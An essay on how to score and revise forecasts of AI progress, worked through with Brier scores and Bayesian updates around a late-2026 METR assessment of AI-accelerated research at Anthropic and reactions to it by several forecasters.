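The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is unusual in publicly grading its own predictions. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the next edition grades. Predictions from the 2018 to 2024 editions produced 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53% if partial hits count as misses.

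It is hard to judge skill from that percentage, because the predictions came without probabilities. Excluding partial hits, 31 of 51 predictions came true, and the same hits and misses could earn very different Brier scores depending on how confident the writers were. If they had been 90% sure of each prediction, their average score would be 0.32, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. If they had been 60% sure of each, it would be 0.24. If they had given 80% to the ones that came true and 30% to the others, it would be 0.06, which would be excellent.

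The hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions were. The State of AI Report points out that most of its predictions were about unusual events, and that a forecaster who always predicted nothing unusual would score well. Getting half of such predictions right could be impressive, but it's impossible to tell how impressive without a base rate. The report's own staff grade the predictions, which matters more in some years than in others. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, three were misses and five were partial hits, so the year's hit rate is 20% if partial hits earn no credit and 45% if they earn half.

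Many of the missed predictions were wrong about timing. In 2023 the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss in 2024, but the prediction came true soon afterwards. A hit rate treats that the same as a prediction that never comes true, whereas a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) would have penalized only the delay.

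When forecasters give probabilities, even three questions can be scored properly. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in several areas during 2025. Epoch AI reports median forecasts of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that AI could give a non-expert meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question, although the same survey's benchmark forecasts were very good.

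### Does skill at near questions carry over?

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the AI Digest survey found that short-run accuracy helped much in choosing between long-run views. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that people who think benchmarks measure the wrong thing can expect general AI to be decades away without expecting slow benchmark progress. Its example is Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has multi-decade timelines and differs from Eli Lifland mainly on this point. If two people forecast the same test scores, the scores can't show which of them is right about the date.

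The forecasting skill of AI systems also weakened when only the form of the question changed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on standard questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted still thought AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. A question about a new phase of AI progress also differs in subject and time span, and forecasters get no feedback on it.

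It helps to pick nearer questions on which rival views disagree. In August 2025, Greenblatt looked back at arguments that progress that year would be very fast. He wrote that if they had been right, AI might by then have had a 50% time horizon of about eight hours, but GPT-5's was just over two. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, and he could count this as evidence against the fastest scenario without waiting for anyone's final date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a dated prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had been more precise and had said what should happen on the way.

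### How far should one observation move a forecast?

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability when evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI progress and gives the fast one a 30% chance of being right and the slow one 70%. Then something happens that the fast model gave a 40% chance and the slow one 4%. The chance that the fast model is right becomes

(0.3 × 40%) / (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 4%) = 12 / 14.8 ≈ 81%

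The update is quicker to calculate with odds. The odds in favor of the fast model started at 3 to 7, and the observation was ten times as likely under that model as under the other, so multiplying by ten gives new odds of 30 to 7.

Someone who started with 5% on the fast model would end at 34%. Two people can therefore agree about what the evidence means, revise correctly, and still end up on opposite sides of 50%.

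In practice, the evidence is usually a report that something has happened, which could be wrong. Suppose investigators announce a speed-up 10% of the time when there hasn't been one. The chance of seeing the announcement is then 46% under the fast model (40% + 0.1 × 60%) and 13.6% under the slow one (4% + 0.1 × 96%). The announcement raises the forecaster's probability that the fast model is right from 30% to 59%, instead of to 81%. A modest chance of error weakens the evidence a lot because, if the slow model is right, a false alarm is more likely than a real speed-up.

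By the same arithmetic, forecasters should expect their revisions to average out to zero. The forecaster in the original example starts at 30%, with a 14.8% chance of making the observation and rising to 81%, and an 85.2% chance of not making it and falling to 21%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is also 30%. Anyone who expects, on average, to be more confident in the fast model next month therefore has a reason to be more confident now.

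A forecaster may still know which direction is more likely. Here a small move down is more likely, balanced by the chance of a large move up. A string of small moves one way can therefore be reasonable as long as the possible surprise hasn't happened. (The one-in-16 figure for Lifland's five successive cuts assumed that both directions were equally likely each time.) A string of large moves one way is harder to justify, because it suggests that the forecaster keeps giving new evidence too little weight. The usual remedy is to move further each time. The rule applies only to the probability of a fixed event, such as a new phase by 2030, because a median date can move later just because time passes.

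### The AI Futures Project's surprise

The AI Futures Project had to make a very large revision in November 2026. Its earlier revisions had gone in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from December 2025, had put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April and again in August 2026, the group moved its dates earlier, and in August Lifland and colleagues said that better modeling and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident".

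METR's assessment of Anthropic came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues concluded from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's estimates imply a pace of 2 with AI and about 1.2 without it. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. That forecast gets a logarithmic score below −3.2, close to the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. Lifland and colleagues also estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August they had judged that events were moving at only 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

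They first filtered the model, which produces a range of forecasts by simulating many futures with different inputs. They kept the inputs' original probabilities, discarded the futures that didn't match METR's estimates, and looked at when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in the rest. This applies Bayes' rule to simulations, and it gave a median date of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because most of the surviving futures had been accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

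Filtering has a weakness when so few simulated futures remain. Those that do are the model's most extreme runs, and in a typical one, AI in September 2026 already chose research directions as well as the median researcher. If something outside the model had caused part of the speed-up, filtering would still attribute all of it to the model's own inputs, and that error would carry into the forecast. So Lifland and colleagues were sensible to try simpler methods as well.

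| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, extended | Late 2027 |
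| Staff reports of labour uplift, extended | Mid-2028 |

Where two dates appear, they come from different assumptions. For the ECI method, the earlier date assumes no meaningful automation a year before, and the later one relies on staff reports of their uplift. Several of the simple methods ignore the extra speed that further automation would bring, which makes their dates later, but the staff reports probably overstate the uplift.

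In the final forecasts, everyone in the group said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The group named METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change.

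The revision was in the right direction, given how badly the old model had done, but its timing is less convincing. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they described their search for the cause of the model's error as highly preliminary. A forecaster who knows that a model failed, but not why, has reason to widen the range of the new forecast as well as shift it.

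### Should they have moved earlier, or less?

Mowshowitz revised his forecast only slightly after METR's assessment, because he had already made major revisions. He argues that anyone who had to make a large revision had made a mistake earlier. He notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Yet Anthropic had already put its speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, and both companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had been saying for some time that their research was getting faster.

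He is partly right. A forecaster who followed Anthropic's documents could have revised the forecast in September and would then have needed a smaller revision in November. But a company's claims about itself deserve less weight, and the documents didn't establish how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's guess of 80% was new, and the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 depends on it.

Mowshowitz also worries that some people moved too far and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

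The economist Karthik Tadepalli came to endorse METR's result after checking it himself on public data, but by 22 November he had become "less and less comfortable" with that position (Tadepalli 2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*). He thinks extra computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much came from AI.

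Tadepalli's second objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. METR studied how far AI had automated AI research. People who expect superintelligence late often accept that AI research will be automated soon, but think progress in other fields will then have to wait for data that can only come from the outside world. METR's assessment contains no evidence about whether those fields will have to wait.

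Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 rises from 20% to 60%. Someone who thinks that, if one arrives, there is a 50% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 should raise their forecast for that AI from 10% to 30%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% should raise theirs only from 2% to 6%. Both forecasts triple, but only the first person has much reason to change plans.

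Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise separates two conclusions that people drew together. He now thinks it much more likely that AI research will be fully automated soon, and moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links: from better models to more research labour, from more labour to more research effort overall, and from more effort to better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously thought. He changed his view of the second only slightly, since a shortage of compute could still hold research back later. If AI did not cause the faster progress, he argues, the third link must be stronger than people thought, because something has to explain the faster pace. Someone who doubts AI's contribution would therefore still need to revise their forecast.

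Most people also had to revise their forecasts based on one heavily redacted document. Anthropic's critics found this unsatisfactory, and so did Cotra, who had called METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as wanting "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

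On 18 November, eight days after the AI Futures Project's forecast, OpenAI published details of its own research that suggested a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site, says scores on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI have grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 1.2 times that, though the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

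The modest figure from OpenAI ought to count against the fast view, because OpenAI's staff use AI heavily too. If the chance of such a figure is 30% under the fast model and 70% under the slow one, the forecaster who had moved to 81% should drop to 65%. Those likelihoods are guesses, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would leave the forecast unchanged. They would not return it to the earlier 30% either. It is fair to accuse anyone who treated METR's central estimate as settled of overreacting, but the accusation is weak against people who only revised their forecasts by a lot.

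### What would move a careful forecaster next?

An observation helps us choose between the fast and slow views only if they give it different probabilities. An AI proof of another famous conjecture would be historic, but it would be weak evidence for the fast view, because many people who expect slow automation of research already think that AI does best in fields where a computer can check the answer. Another poll in which Anthropic's staff report a huge uplift would be likely under both views.

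The observations in the table should separate them better. The thresholds are rough.

| What to watch | Latest value | Points to an earlier date | Points to a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's AECI | 1.9 times the old rate | The next few models keep up this rate or beat it | The rate falls to 1.4 or below |
| Growth of OpenAI's version of the ECI | 16.4 points a year | It nears 28, twice Epoch AI's figure | It stays below about 18 |
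| OpenAI's agents on research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% success in March 2026, 35% in October | Above 66% by May 2027 | Below 50% by May 2027 |
| Who has the main ideas for new models | Mostly people | Staff credit AI with most of them | Still people at the end of 2027 |
| Spending on experiments | Its share of the speed-up is in dispute | Spending levels off and the pace holds | The pace drops along with spending |

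The 66% comes from extending the recent trend. Between March and October, the odds of success on those tasks rose 3.6-fold, from 0.15 to 0.54. The same rise over another seven months would bring the odds to 1.9, which is a 66% chance of success. This figure is uncertain because staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve. A fixed set of tasks would be a better guide.

The row about ideas may matter most for whether acceleration continues. According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people. Some pretraining specialists had worked out solutions with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

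Anthropic has promised an analysis of its own pace, which could settle part of the argument about spending. If the analysis separates the contributions of AI, staff and experimental compute, it will be more useful to forecasters than another overall estimate near two.

Forecasters should also say beforehand how much each possible result would change their forecast, because afterwards it is easy to interpret any result as fitting it. A forecaster at Redwood Research had predicted in writing that AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long. The written prediction made the error clear, and the forecaster raised the expected rate of progress.

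A year that passes without the event is also evidence. Suppose someone assigns a 70% probability to a fast model of AI progress and 30% to a slow one, and the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 80% under the fast model and 13% under the slow one. The combined chance is 60%, in line with "probably in 2027". If the year ends without one, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the probability of the fast model should fall from 70% to about 35%.
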